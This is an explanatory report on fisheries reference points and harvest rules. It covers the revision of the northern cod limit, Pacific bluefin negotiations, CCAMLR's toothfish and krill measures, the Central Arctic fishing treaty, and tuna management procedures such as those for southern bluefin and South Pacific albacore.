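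Managers can also set catches for a poorly known stock by following its trend, without a biomass limit. For years ICES used such a rule, often called "2 over 3", for stocks that had a survey index but no full assessment. The rule multiplies the previous catch advice by the ratio of the average index over the last two years to the average over the three years before. Suppose the last advice was 50 and the five index values are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The ratio is 0.6/1.0, which would give 30, but the rule caps changes at 20%, so the advice is 40. If scientists don't know whether the stock is already depleted, they take off a further 20%, which leaves 32.

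That last cut matters because the trend alone doesn't show how many fish there should be. If a stock has collapsed and stays collapsed, the ratio is 1, and without the cut the rule would leave the catch unchanged.

### When a settled limit becomes wrong

Under paragraph 6, States are expected to revise provisional values. The Agreement is less explicit about other reference points, but Article 6(3)(b) requires States to determine them from the best scientific information available, so States can hardly ignore new findings. Because limits can be revised, a State whose stock has crossed one could lower the limit instead of rebuilding the stock, which would take much longer.

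Sometimes lowering it is right. Suppose hunger starts to kill an extra tenth of the example stock each year. Growth becomes

0.4B(1 − B/1,000) − 0.1B = 0.3B(1 − B/750)

so every value that managers calculated from the old growth curve is now out of date:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfished biomass | 1,000 | 750 |
| BMSY | 500 | 375 |
| Limit, at 40% of BMSY | 200 | 150 |
| FMSY | 0.20 | 0.15 |
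| MSY | 100 | 56 |
| Yearly growth at a biomass of 180 | 59 | 41 |

If managers fish at 80% of the new FMSY, the stock settles at 450. Under the old threshold of 500, they would have to keep cutting catches from a stock they were managing well. If the extra mortality were 0.32 instead of 0.1, the stock would settle at 200 even with no fishing, so closing the fishery could never bring it above the old limit.

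But the same table shows why revising a limit can mislead. A stock of 180 was below its limit before the change and is above it afterwards, only because the limit was lowered when the stock began to grow 30% more slowly.

Managers can use the fishing rate to check whether they are revising consistently. A fall in productivity that justifies a lower biomass limit also lowers FMSY, here by a quarter. If managers lower only the biomass limit, they are accounting for the fall in productivity only where doing so permits more fishing.

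### Northern cod

Northern cod, the stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. The stock fell by more than 90% in the early 1990s, and Canada imposed a moratorium in 1992. From 2010, Canadian scientists used the average spawning biomass of the 1980s as the limit, because that was the last period in which they had seen a medium number of young fish. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, they said at the time that the limit should be re-evaluated once there were data from higher stock sizes.

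The limit later acquired legal force. Canada's Fisheries Act requires the minister to develop a rebuilding plan when a major stock is at or below its limit (Marentette, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Proceedings of the Limit Reference Points and the Fish Stocks Provisions*). Regulations applied that duty to northern cod in April 2022. When Fisheries and Oceans Canada planned an October 2023 review of the cod model, the stock was below its limit and officials were writing the rebuilding plan, according to the department's *Terms of Reference*.

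The review replaced the 1980s average with 40% of BMSY. The table gives the limit implied by each assessment, calculated by dividing the estimated biomass by the published ratio of biomass to the limit. Weights are in thousand tonnes.

| Year of the estimate | Assessment | Spawning biomass | Ratio to limit | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Old model, old limit | 411 | 0.52 | 790 |
| 2021 | New model, October 2023 | 368 | 1.16 | 317 |
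| 2021 | New model, March 2024 | 423 | 1.53 | 276 |
| 2024 | New model, March 2024 | 342 | 1.24 | 276 |

Between the first and second rows, the estimate of the stock fell, yet the stock moved from about half its limit to above it. Fisheries and Oceans Canada openly attributed the change to a lower limit, not to more cod. The size of the revision is less clear. The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit as "roughly 40% higher" than the new one. The published ratios imply that the old limit was about two and a half times as high, which would make the new limit roughly 40% *of* the old one.

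The scientific case for a new limit was reasonable. The old model began in 1983, when the stock was already far below its size in the 1960s. Scientists extended it back to 1954 by adding landings and tagging records. They also added surveys of juvenile cod, which let them estimate how the number of young depends on the number of adults, and so calculate BMSY. A limit based on BMSY accounts for the survival and growth of young fish as well as their number. The most common limit in Canada is 40% of BMSY.

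Paul Regular, a department scientist who worked on the new model, nevertheless wanted to keep a limit based on the supply of young fish. In *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (2025), he proposed the spawning biomass that produces half the maximum number of young, mainly because it was more stable than 40% of BMSY. Across three versions of the model with different assumptions about natural mortality, his limit varied by 48,000 tonnes, while 40% of BMSY varied by about 260,000 tonnes.

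The choice of years mattered even more. One Canadian policy favours averaging over the longest possible record, while a later guideline favours present conditions. In one version of the model, Regular found that this choice changed BMSY by about a million tonnes. A limit set at 40 per cent of BMSY would therefore move by about 400,000 tonnes, more than the entire spawning stock in 2024. The review used the whole record. As a compromise, Regular suggested keeping the limit steady and using MSY estimates to adjust the catch, which would let managers respond to a less productive sea without redefining serious harm.

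The March 2024 assessment confirmed his concern. The implied limit had already fallen from 317,000 to 276,000 tonnes in five months. Fisheries and Oceans Canada reported that the limit kept falling as scientists added data, because higher natural mortality lowers BMSY. It warned that the same weight of fish would then appear healthier, which is the problem the example stock showed. The department also could not apply the consistency check, because it had never set a limit on fishing mortality for northern cod or a threshold for starting to cut catches.

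In June 2024 the Canadian government ended the moratorium and set a total allowable catch of 18,000 tonnes. Boats had already been taking about 13,000 tonnes a year in a restricted inshore fishery. The assessment had estimated a 22% chance that the stock was below its new limit, while ICES accepts only a 5% chance. Given the uncertainty in this assessment, ICES's formula would have placed the buffer at about 1.6 times the limit, but the stock was estimated at only 1.2 times the limit.

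Closing the fishery would not have helped much, though. Capelin, the small fish that cod depend on, were at about a tenth of their level before the collapse, and in 2023 the cod's natural mortality was 0.59 while fishing mortality was 0.02. The projected chance that the stock would be below the limit by 2027 was 42% with no catch and 49% with a catch of about 20,000 tonnes. The stock had less than an even chance of growing at any catch level, including zero.

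The revision doesn't look like a pretext. Scientists had called for it in advance, the data were new, and the department published both ratios. Conservationists, the fishing industry and a scientist from Norway's Institute of Marine Research attended the review. The fishers' union had lobbied for a new model and limit for several years and welcomed the result, according to FFAW-Unifor's *Turning the Tide* (2023). But Oceana Canada (2023), a conservation group, was also "encouraged" by the new model, and Oceans North's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023) supported evidence-based management.

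The timing is more troubling, because everyone at the review knew that the stock was below its limit and that a legal duty depended on it. They could see what each formula would lead to before choosing one, and even an honest group can prefer the convenient answer when two are defensible. Canada would have had a stronger defence if it had decided in 2010 what kind of limit would replace the 1980s average when the data arrived.

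Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) estimated that the stock was at twice its limit, and found that the model had been underestimating spawning biomass. That is encouraging, but the ratio of the stock to its limit can rise because there are more fish or because the limit has fallen again.

### Pacific bluefin tuna

Negotiators changed the name of a limit for Pacific bluefin tuna but kept its value. The stock crosses the ocean, so the WCPFC and the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) manage it together. The Joint IATTC and WCPFC-NC Working Group's draft for the July 2026 meeting, *Interim Pacific Bluefin Tuna Management Procedure* (2026), used both "limit reference point" and "2nd control point" for a spawning biomass of 7.7% of the unfished level.

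In August the United States said that it preferred "second control point" throughout because it was closer to the meaning in the procedure. Japan then asked to replace "threshold reference point" with "first control point" for consistency, and the other members agreed. The Joint IATTC and WCPFC-NC Working Group (2026) recorded no further reason. Japan, the United States and Mexico submitted the version with the new terms to the IATTC's meeting in Lisbon, which opened on 31 August.

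There is a reasonable argument for the new name, because 7.7% is an operational control point in Taylor and colleagues' terms. The rule begins to reduce fishing when the stock falls to 20% of its unfished level, and cuts it to its minimum at 7.7%. At that minimum, the average young fish can still spawn 70% as much over its life as it would without fishing. The target is 27.5%.

But the objectives in IATTC's *Interim Pacific Bluefin Tuna Management Procedure* (2026) also require a probability of at least 90% that spawning biomass is above the second control point, 7.7%. That control point therefore serves as a limit reference point, even if it isn't called one.

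The name could matter in a legal argument. The Agreement requires a very low risk of crossing "limit reference points", so a State that wanted to avoid a cut might claim that this stock no longer had a limit reference point. The claim would be weak, because the Annex defines a precautionary reference point by what it measures and how managers use it, and the procedure still lists 7.7% under the heading "Reference Points". But the claim would be easier to dismiss if the negotiators had kept both names.

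The low limit for bluefin is a bigger concern than the label. The WCPFC treats 20% as the limit for bigeye, yellowfin and albacore, but for bluefin 20% is only the level at which cuts begin. For the example stock, the bluefin limit would be 77 instead of 200.

The rule normally allows catch limits to change by no more than 25% between two-year periods, unless the stock is below the second control point. The negotiators also raised this maximum to 35% for 2027–2028, which added 1,187 tonnes of large fish to the western Pacific's limit. Of this, 40 tonnes went to the United States, and the negotiators transferred the other 1,147 to the eastern Pacific, where it counts as 757 tonnes under a conversion factor.

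The exception is open, small and temporary, but it suspends a stability clause to allow a larger increase in the catch limit, and the negotiators used the extra fish to settle how the catch would be divided. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a non-governmental organization attending the August meeting, urged members not to make ad hoc changes in future and to accept any decreases the procedure requires. Scientists had tested a set of candidate rules beforehand, but they are not due to simulate the adopted version until 2027, after its first catch limits take effect.

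### Clauses for exceptional circumstances

Most modern procedures include a list of findings that may justify departing from the rule. The bluefin draft defines exceptional circumstances as events outside the range of scenarios that scientists used to test it. They include:

- a biomass, fishing rate or catch rate outside the simulated range
- a substantial change in the fleets or in what scientists know about the fish's biology
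- a consistently low supply of young fish
- missing data or an unreliable assessment

The draft says that the clause is not for "making regular, small adjustments". It also excludes catches above the limit, because managers can control those. Otherwise members could overfish and then cite that as a reason to suspend the rule. The exclusion is incomplete, since under another paragraph, scientists would consider whether repeated overshoots in the eastern Pacific count as exceptional.

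Such a clause makes evasion harder because a member that wants to suspend the rule must point to a finding, and scientists check for one every year. Some findings are easy to verify, such as a catch rate outside the simulated range. Others, such as a "substantial" change in the fleet, are open to argument. The draft also doesn't set the response in advance. Scientists advise on severity and possible actions, the commissions decide, and no default catch limit applies in the meantime.

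A commission can also avoid the clause by amending the procedure directly. For skipjack, the WCPFC's scientists identified no exceptional circumstances in 2023 or 2024. In 2025 the commission still extended the procedure's first period from three years to four, as a one-time change. Limits calculated from data up to 2022 will therefore still apply in 2027. The delay probably did little harm, because catches and effort were below the permitted levels in 2024 and the 2025 assessment put the stock close to its target. But it shows that a list of permitted exceptions binds members only until they choose to rewrite the measure that contains it.

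The clause depends heavily on the range of simulations, as bigeye tuna shows. The WCPFC is still developing a procedure for this stock, and its scientists had based their simulated stocks on a 2023 assessment. In 2026 a new assessment suggested that bigeye was more depleted than any of the simulated stocks, with a greater risk of being below the limit. The scientific committee could not agree to accept the assessment, but it asked for new simulations that covered the lower levels and advised that the disagreement should not delay the procedure. If the commission had already adopted a rule tested on the older range, the same finding could have given members grounds to suspend it just when the stock appeared to need it most.

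## What must be done before a new fishery is understood?

Managers of a new fishery have no catch history against which to check a provisional reference point. Under Article 6(6) of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, States must first adopt cautious measures "as soon as possible", including limits on catch and on fishing effort, such as the number of boats. These measures stay in force until there are enough data to assess whether the stock can sustain the fishery. States must then replace them with measures based on that assessment, and the new measures must, if appropriate, let the fishery grow gradually.

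Catch limits and effort limits guard against different mistakes. If managers don't know whether an unfished stock weighs 1,000 tonnes or 200, a catch limit of 50 tonnes could remove 5% of it or 25%. A fleet small enough to take 5% of the stock in either case would catch 50 tonnes from the larger stock or 10 from the smaller. But an effort limit alone fails if the boats find fish more easily than expected, and then the catch limit restrains them.

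The first stage ends when the data are sufficient, not on a fixed date, so a fleet that wants a bigger catch has a reason to help collect them. But Article 6(6) doesn't specify who must collect the data, who decides that they are sufficient, or how small a "cautious" catch is. It also doesn't require a ban, which the distant-water States were unlikely to accept after objecting to moratoria in 1994. Three arrangements in polar waters show how differently States can fill these gaps.

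| Arrangement | Who must produce the data | What ends the restriction | Can managers learn in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory toothfish fisheries, Antarctic | The States that fish, under a plan written by scientists | Enough information to estimate the yield, judge effects on other species and advise on catches | Yes, because boats may fish only if they collect data |
| Central Arctic Ocean agreement | All the parties, through a joint research programme | A decision by consensus, based on the science, and a body or interim rules to manage fishing | Yes, through research, but exploratory fishing needs further rules |
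| Krill trigger level, Antarctic | Members collectively, with a monitoring plan still unfinished | Agreement on how to divide the catch among smaller areas | Yes, but the catch is not tied to what managers need to learn |

### Exploratory fishing for toothfish

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing around Antarctica. It has 27 members and decides by consensus. CCAMLR classes a fishery as new if, for example, nobody has ever submitted catch and effort data for its species and fishing method in that area. A new fishery then becomes an exploratory one. Most of these exploratory fisheries are for toothfish, large predatory fish that boats catch on long lines of hooks in deep water.

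CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 21-02 (2017)* (2017) sets out the procedure for exploratory fisheries:

1. CCAMLR's Scientific Committee writes a Data Collection Plan, which lists the data needed for a stock assessment and can direct where the boats fish.
2. By 1 June before the season, each member that wants to fish names its vessels and submits an operations plan, including its gear and the largest catch it proposes. It also commits itself to carrying out the Data Collection Plan. For toothfish in four areas, it must submit a research plan as well.
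3. Groups of scientists review the plans, and the Scientific Committee advises the Commission. Nobody considers a plan that arrives late.
4. The Commission sets a catch limit for the year, at a level "not substantially above" what the data collection requires.
5. Each boat uses only the gear in its plan and carries a scientific observer.
6. The member submits the data. If it fails to, its boats may not continue in that fishery until it has done so and the Scientific Committee has had a chance to review them.

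CCAMLR's *Mesure de conservation 21-02 (2025)* keeps these steps, but scientists normally review an approved multi-year plan only every second year after the first.

In the fourth step, managers base the catch limit on how much they need to find out, whereas they normally base it on what the stock can yield. This is possible partly because boats can tag toothfish and release them. Suppose they tag 2,000 fish and the next season catch 5,000, of which 10 carry tags. If tagged fish are 0.2% of the catch, they are probably about 0.2% of the stock, so there are about a million fish. (This ignores deaths and lost tags.) With 10 tags found, the estimate has an error of about 32%. To halve it, the boats need to find 40 tags, either by catching 20,000 fish or by tagging 8,000 and still catching 5,000. The second option kills far fewer fish, so a catch limit based on data needs can stay small.

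The procedure works less well when members disagree about how to collect the data. Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами*, which gives the Russian view of CCAMLR's 2026 meeting, reports that a five-country toothfish research programme in one area off East Antarctica has been in effect closed since 2018. Russia blames the closure on the programme's poor results and will accept work there only if all the boats use the same gear and fish at randomly chosen sites. The demand has some scientific merit, because standard gear would make the catch rates easier to compare. But CCAMLR works by consensus, so one member's doubts about a method can stop the research that might settle them.

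### The central Arctic Ocean

Ice covered the high seas around the North Pole all year until recently, and nobody has ever fished there commercially. On 3 October 2018, nine countries and the European Union signed a treaty at Ilulissat, Greenland, to keep commercial fishing out for the time being. It entered into force on 25 June 2021 (Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*). The treaty covers 2.8 million square kilometres, according to The Arctic Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2025).

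The ban on commercial fishing in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* is conditional, although people often call the treaty a moratorium until 2037. Parties may let their vessels fish commercially only under the measures of a regional fisheries management organization (RFMO) or under interim measures they set themselves. To set interim measures, they must first decide, on the scientific evidence, to start negotiating a new RFMO, and then agree on ways to keep the stocks sustainable. These decisions require consensus, so any one party can keep the ban in place during the treaty's term. However, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission already has authority over part of the area, and under the treaty's wording its members could permit fishing there without waiting for a new RFMO.

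The treaty lasts for 16 years, to June 2037, and then renews every five years unless a party formally objects. After 2037, therefore, a single party could end the ban, which it could previously have kept in place by itself. A party can also withdraw at any time on six months' notice.

The treaty sets separate terms for exploratory fishing. The parties had three years to agree on detailed measures, which must limit the fishing in duration, scope and scale and require it to rest on sound science and fit the joint research programme. A State must tell the other parties its plans and let them comment, but it doesn't need their approval. Afterwards it must report the results.

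The parties missed the deadline of 25 June 2024 for agreeing on exploratory fishing measures. *Nations Push Back the Timeline for Arctic Fishing Rules*, in The Maritime Executive, reported that they postponed it to a meeting in Norway in June 2025. The record of that year's meeting, CAOFA (2025), lists the measures on the agenda again. A party may authorize exploratory fishing only under agreed measures, so the area stays closed to it during the delay and the parties have to learn from research. Their joint research programme begins with two or three years of mapping and then monitors changes in the fish and the ecosystem.

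In the title of *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium*, Calderwood and Ulmer (2023) call the treaty a rare example of precaution in fisheries management. The American diplomat who chaired the negotiations suggested, in an article that Head Topics reposted as *Bright Spot in the Arctic*, that it may be the best example in international law. He also reported that the ban still held five years after the treaty took effect and that Russia was still cooperating on the science. That is impressive given the war in Ukraine. But the parties thought commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable there soon, so no government had to tell its fleet to stop. The treaty is good evidence that States can agree to wait before a fishery starts, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to pause fishing once boats are making money.

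### The krill trigger level

Antarctic krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. The main fishery is in CCAMLR's Area 48, in the Atlantic sector, which includes the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula (Subarea 48.1). The overall catch limit there is 5.61 million tonnes a year, but the fleets may not take more than 620,000 tonnes, which CCAMLR calls the trigger level, until members agree on how to divide the overall limit among smaller areas. The trigger level is an amount of catch, unlike a threshold reference point, which describes the state of the stock. Fishing stops for the season when the fleets reach it.

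The figure is the sum of the largest past catches in each subarea, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025), and did not come from an assessment. Even so, it is less than 1% of the whole stock, which a 2019 survey estimated at roughly 63 million tonnes, as The Fish Site points out. The worry is that boats may take most of the catch from a few places where predators feed. To prevent this, CCAMLR added a second measure in 2009 that set a maximum share for each subarea, including 155,000 tonnes for Subarea 48.1.

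The shares lapsed in late 2024. Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy (2024) say in *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* that China and Russia blocked their renewal, after members had failed to agree on larger krill catches together with a protected area near the Peninsula. Australia and the United States later blamed one member, without naming it. China replied in the 2025 meeting report that no delegation had asked for the shares to end, because the measure was written to expire if members did not agree.

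The effect showed within a season. In 2024/25 the fleets exceeded the trigger level for the first time, by 4,917 tonnes, and the fishery closed early, in August 2025. About 58% of the catch, or some 362,000 tonnes, came from Subarea 48.1, more than twice the old share. The Scientific Committee advised that this could not have happened under the lapsed measure, although sea ice may also have affected where the boats went.

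Most members read the committee's advice as a clear finding that the trigger level alone is not precautionary. China replied that fleets naturally gather where the krill are, and that there was no evidence of harm. Russia wanted scientific criteria for measuring the effect on the ecosystem before dividing the catch. Article 6(2) of the Fish Stocks Agreement would rule out either argument as a reason for having no measure. China's argument that the old shares were out of date was stronger. Scientists had already accepted a limit of 668,101 tonnes for Subarea 48.1, based on the best available science, which is more than four times the old share. But that limit also exceeds the trigger level for all of Area 48, so members could not use it in full without first raising the trigger level.

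At the October 2025 meeting, members came fairly close to a two-year compromise. The competing proposals would all have raised the limit for Subarea 48.1, spread the catch over smaller areas and seasons, and included monitoring. They differed mainly on whether to raise the trigger level and whether to close some areas to fishing. Many members would also have accepted keeping the old shares for another year, but none of these options won consensus.

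The 2026 season also closed early, in August. The chief executive of Aker QRILL, a krill company, said the closure "proves that the system works" (Aqua Culture Asia Pacific's *Antarctic krill fishery set to close this week*). He was right about the total catch, but a total limit cannot stop the fleets from concentrating in one subarea.

CCAMLR's meeting of 19–30 October 2026 again ended without new krill rules. Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*, based on information from Russia's fisheries institute, reports no consensus on dividing the trigger level among subareas. The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* carries a similar account from conservation groups, which are on the opposite side of the dispute. Norway's proposal for larger catches also failed, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected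 areas and krill rules*. The 2026/27 season will therefore be the third in which boats may take the whole 620,000-tonne trigger level wherever they like, first come, first served.

The trigger level survived this deadlock because it stays in force until members agree on something else. The area shares lapsed because renewing them required every member's agreement, so a member that wanted fewer restrictions could end them by refusing. The Arctic treaty is a little safer. One party can end it in 2037, but only by formally objecting, and a disagreement over what should replace it would not be enough.

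### Does a ban on fishing also stop the data?

ICCAT's albacore rule keeps a minimum catch so that data continue to come in. The same concern leads some people to object to strict limits on new fisheries, because a ban that lasts until the stock is understood might never end.

Research vessels can supply part of the missing information, and the Arctic treaty expressly allows them to catch fish for science. A survey done before anyone has fished measures the unfished biomass directly, so managers don't have to infer it later from a depleted stock. Surveys also avoid a bias in commercial data, which comes from boats that go where catches are best. Russia made a similar argument at the 2026 meeting when it asked for international surveys of toothfish near South Georgia to get estimates independent of the fishery.

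The objection is stronger when it comes to growth. An unfished stock doesn't grow, whatever its r, so managers can test a borrowed or estimated growth rate only by letting someone fish. A small catch may not teach them much, though. Suppose two stocks both start at 1,000 and the fleets fish them for ten years:

| Catch a year | Biomass if r = 0.4 | Biomass if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 975 | 954 |
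| 40 | 890 | 799 |

If surveys have an error of 20%, nobody could detect the difference in the first row, though repeated surveys might detect the one in the second. But the catch in the second row is already four-fifths of the most the slower stock can sustain, which is 50 a year. Managers who want to learn quickly have to accept more risk, so it makes sense to spend money on surveys and tagging before increasing the catch.

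In the closed research area off East Antarctica, learning stopped when the fishing did, although a dispute over methods kept the area closed. Continued fishing doesn't guarantee an answer either. Fleets have caught krill around the Antarctic Peninsula for decades, and CCAMLR's members still disagree about whether concentrated fishing harms the animals that feed there. Catch records show where the boats went and how much they took, but finding out whether penguins and seals went short of food requires studying the animals directly.

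## How many regional bodies use such rules, and do they work?

RFMOs had adopted 12 harvest strategies (another name for management procedures) by late 2024 and planned to adopt another 20 by the end of 2025, according to *How Harvest Strategies Are Revolutionising Fisheries Management* (Galland and Miller, 2024). Galland and Miller wrote for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for these strategies. The table shows the main bodies' progress by late 2026, counting a procedure as tested if scientists simulated it before adoption.

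| Body | Tested procedures, with year of adoption | Simpler rules, gaps and work in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) | Southern bluefin (2011, replaced in 2019) | No limit reference point |
| ICCAT (Atlantic) | North Atlantic albacore (2021), Atlantic bluefin (2022), north Atlantic swordfish (2024), skipjack (2025) | Interim control rule for albacore (2017) |
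| Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) | Bigeye (2022), skipjack and swordfish (2024) | Control rule for skipjack (2016); yellowfin catch limit and national quotas (2026) |
| WCPFC (western Pacific) | Skipjack (2022), North Pacific albacore (2023), South Pacific albacore (2025) | Pacific bluefin rebuilding rules (2023) and procedure agreed by a joint working group (2026); bigeye and yellowfin still in development |
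| IATTC (eastern Pacific) | North Pacific albacore (2023) | Pacific bluefin, jointly with WCPFC |
| Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization | Greenland halibut (2010, since revised) | Review of its whole precautionary framework |
| North Pacific Fisheries Commission | None | Interim control rule for Pacific saury (in force by 2024) |
| CCAMLR (Antarctic) | None | Fixed decision rules for krill and toothfish (1990s) |

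Only two of the tested procedures date from 2025 or 2026, so the plan for 20 more was far too optimistic, even allowing for stocks missing from the table. Still, Galland and Miller estimate that harvest strategies now cover more than half of the world's tuna catch.

For other species, reference points are more common than complete rules. The European Union told the United Nations that the number of northeast Atlantic stocks managed at maximum sustainable yield (MSY) rose from 5 in 2009 to 62 in 2020. The North Pacific Fisheries Commission bars its members from expanding fisheries for its priority species until scientists have assessed the stock. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't specify what to do when a stock declines.

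### Why it took two decades

States agreed in 1995 to decide their responses in advance, but the first procedure for a tuna stock came 16 years later, and most came more than 25 years later. A foundation backed by the tuna industry checked 19 tropical and temperate tuna stocks against the certification standard of the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) and found that none had the reference points and well-defined control rules the standard required (ISSF 2013). The 19 apparently excluded southern bluefin, which already had a procedure. Most of the stocks that failed did so because they lacked these rules, not because they were in poor condition.

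Scientific disagreement caused part of the delay. The CCSBT failed for almost a decade to agree on a catch limit because its members disputed the stock assessments, as *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) describes. The commission started work on a management procedure in 2002 and took nine years to adopt one.

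In the western Pacific, purse seiners, which net whole schools of fish, mainly target skipjack but also catch young bigeye and yellowfin. A rule for one species therefore affects the others. Soh and Scott report in *Development of Harvest Strategies in the WCPFC* that the commission can't meet its objectives for both bigeye and yellowfin. The WCPFC decided to settle the bigeye target first and then see what it would mean for yellowfin.

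The first candidate rules for bigeye would have controlled only the tropical longline fleet, which takes about 27% of the catch. Members then asked for versions that also cover purse seiners, because otherwise the longline fleet would bear all the adjustment. Soh and Scott also mention poor data from Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, and scientists' growing workload. These problems don't explain why the WCPFC waited until 2014 to set up a programme for developing harvest strategies.

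Southern bluefin's decline to about a twentieth of its original size ended the delay for that stock. South Pacific albacore was much healthier, at about 48% of its historical level, but the MSC had announced that from 2026 it would not certify fisheries for this stock unless they were under a harvest strategy. Edward Carver, a journalist, reports that this helped push governments to act. After failing to agree in 2024, they reached a deal in the final hours of their December 2025 meeting, just before the deadline.

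The certification standard already required control rules in 2010, but governments seem to have acted only when their fleets stood to lose the label by a known date. They also faced pressure from a bloc of 17 Pacific island nations that had been pushing for the albacore strategy, and other RFMOs had by then shown that such rules were workable.

### Southern bluefin tuna

The CCSBT adopted its first procedure, the Bali Procedure, in October 2011. It aimed for a 70% probability of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its original spawning biomass by 2035. The CCSBT set catch limits for three years at a time and allowed each to differ from the last by no more than 3,000 tonnes. It ignored changes of less than 100 tonnes.

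The standard control rule, with a limit at 20% of unfished biomass, would have closed fishing on a stock at 5%. The CCSBT instead raised the global catch limit from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 10,449 in 2012 and 10,949 in 2013, according to The Fish Site's *Quota for southern bluefin tuna increases*. Simulations suggested that the stock could rebuild while fishing continued, but the plan allowed it 24 years to do so.

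The stock recovered much sooner. Galland and Miller report that it reached 20% in less than ten years while the catch limit rose by 87%. The commission's own estimates support this. CCSBT put the stock at 23% of its original level in the 2023 assessment (range 21–29%) and 28% in the 2026 assessment (range 21–37%). Both ranges are entirely above the first goal. These estimates measure the eggs and young that the stock can produce, so they are not exactly comparable with the 5%.

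Not all the credit belongs to the procedure. In 2009, two years before adopting it, members negotiated a cut of about 20%, from 11,810 tonnes to 9,449, after scientists had seen no sign of rebuilding at the old limit. They made the hardest decision through ordinary bargaining in a crisis and began using the formula only once the catch was lower, and so far it has never required a cut.

The formula did help end the quarrel over assessments. The current version, the Cape Town Procedure, uses only three data series, and CCSBT keeps it separate from the full stock assessment. One series is the fleet's catch rate. The other two use DNA:

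- For gene tagging, scientists take tissue from two-year-old fish, release them, and later look for the same DNA in the catch. As with ordinary tags, fewer matches mean more fish.
- For close-kin analysis, they look for parents and offspring among the samples. In a large stock, two sampled fish are less likely to be related.

Neither DNA method has the main weakness of catch rates, which depend on how efficiently the boats fish. Scientists still do a full assessment to see whether the stock is recovering, but members can disagree about the assessment without renegotiating the catch limit.

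The CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* gives the new goal as an even chance of reaching 30% by 2035, and the commission now expects to reach that level by 2028. Its resolution, quoted by CCSBT (2025), says the procedure shall be used "to guide the setting" of the catch limit, so members may depart from the result. In practice they have followed it closely. In 2025 scientists recommended raising the limit from 20,647 tonnes to 23,647 tonnes for 2027–2029, and in 2026 the commission agreed to that limit.

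It did so even though the scientists had declared exceptional circumstances because the 2025 catch rate was unusually high. Since this surprise was good news, it is a poor test of whether members would accept bad news.

Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin tuna catch* (2025) found that members were arguing over national shares, not the total catch. Shares are also enforced to some extent. Indonesia agreed to give up 91.3 tonnes of its share each year until 2026 to make up for an earlier overcatch. Since 2018, CCSBT has required members to count all the fish they kill, including discards and recreational catches. The simulations also allow for some illegal fishing.

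### South Pacific albacore

Under the procedure for South Pacific albacore, the limit is 20% of unfished spawning potential, and the accepted risk of the stock falling below it is 20%. The target is 4% below the stock's average condition in 2017–2019. An earlier target was meant to raise southern longliners' catch rates to 8% above their 2013 level, which shows how much a target can depend on what boats need to earn.

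Every three years, scientists compare the stock's recent condition with its condition in 2017–2019. WCPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure for South Pacific Albacore* (2025) turns the ratio into a catch limit:

| Condition relative to 2017–2019 | Yearly catch limit, in tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1.59 | 66,389 |
| 0.94 to 1.29 | 56,096 |
| 0.37 | 10,293 |

The flat middle section keeps the catch steady through ordinary changes in the stock. Below 0.94, the formula cuts the catch steeply. But a stability clause prevents the catch limit from falling by more than 5% or rising by more than 10% from one three-year period to the next, even when the stock is low.

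Suppose the ratio dropped to 0.37 when the catch limit was 56,096 tonnes. The formula would give a new limit of 10,293 tonnes, but the clause would allow a cut of only 5%, to 53,291. At that rate, with one cut every three years, the limit would take about a century to reach 10,293. ICCAT avoided this problem with north Atlantic albacore by lifting its restriction on changes once the stock is below the threshold.

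Members could make a faster cut only through the clause for exceptional circumstances, which does not set the response in advance. In an emergency, they would have to negotiate again, and the formula would be little more than an argument for one side.

The procedure did pass its simulations. Soh and Scott report that all the shortlisted candidates had a high probability of keeping the stock above its limit. The stock starts far above 20%, so a slow response is less dangerous than it would be for a depleted stock. The clause would matter most if the stock declined more sharply than in the simulations.

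It also delays the first cut. Carver puts the 2024 catch in the area at roughly 65,000 tonnes. The first limit is based on the 2023 catch. If that was about the same, it would take three cuts of up to 5% to reach 56,096 tonnes. The third would come in 2033, when the measure expires unless the commission renews it.

Taiwan, one of the two largest harvesters, still objected that the reduction would put hundreds of fishers and crew out of work even though the stock was not overfished. The deal needed consensus, and Taiwan accepted it after pressing for a higher baseline. The slow pace probably made the deal easier to accept.

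The procedure covers only longline and troll fishing south of 10°S. It assumes that boats elsewhere will keep catching 27,667 tonnes a year, which is about a third of the total catch when the procedure's limit is 56,096 tonnes. It also doesn't yet divide the catch among countries or between the high seas and national waters, which the WCPFC planned to work on in 2026.

### Skipjack in two oceans

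The WCPFC's procedure for skipjack has operated since 2024. Its formula produces a multiplier rather than a single catch limit. The commission applies the multiplier to past levels of fishing: purse seine effort in 2012, pole-and-line effort in 2001–2004, and the domestic catches of Indonesia and the Philippines in 2016–2018. A multiplier of 0.9 would cut each by a tenth.

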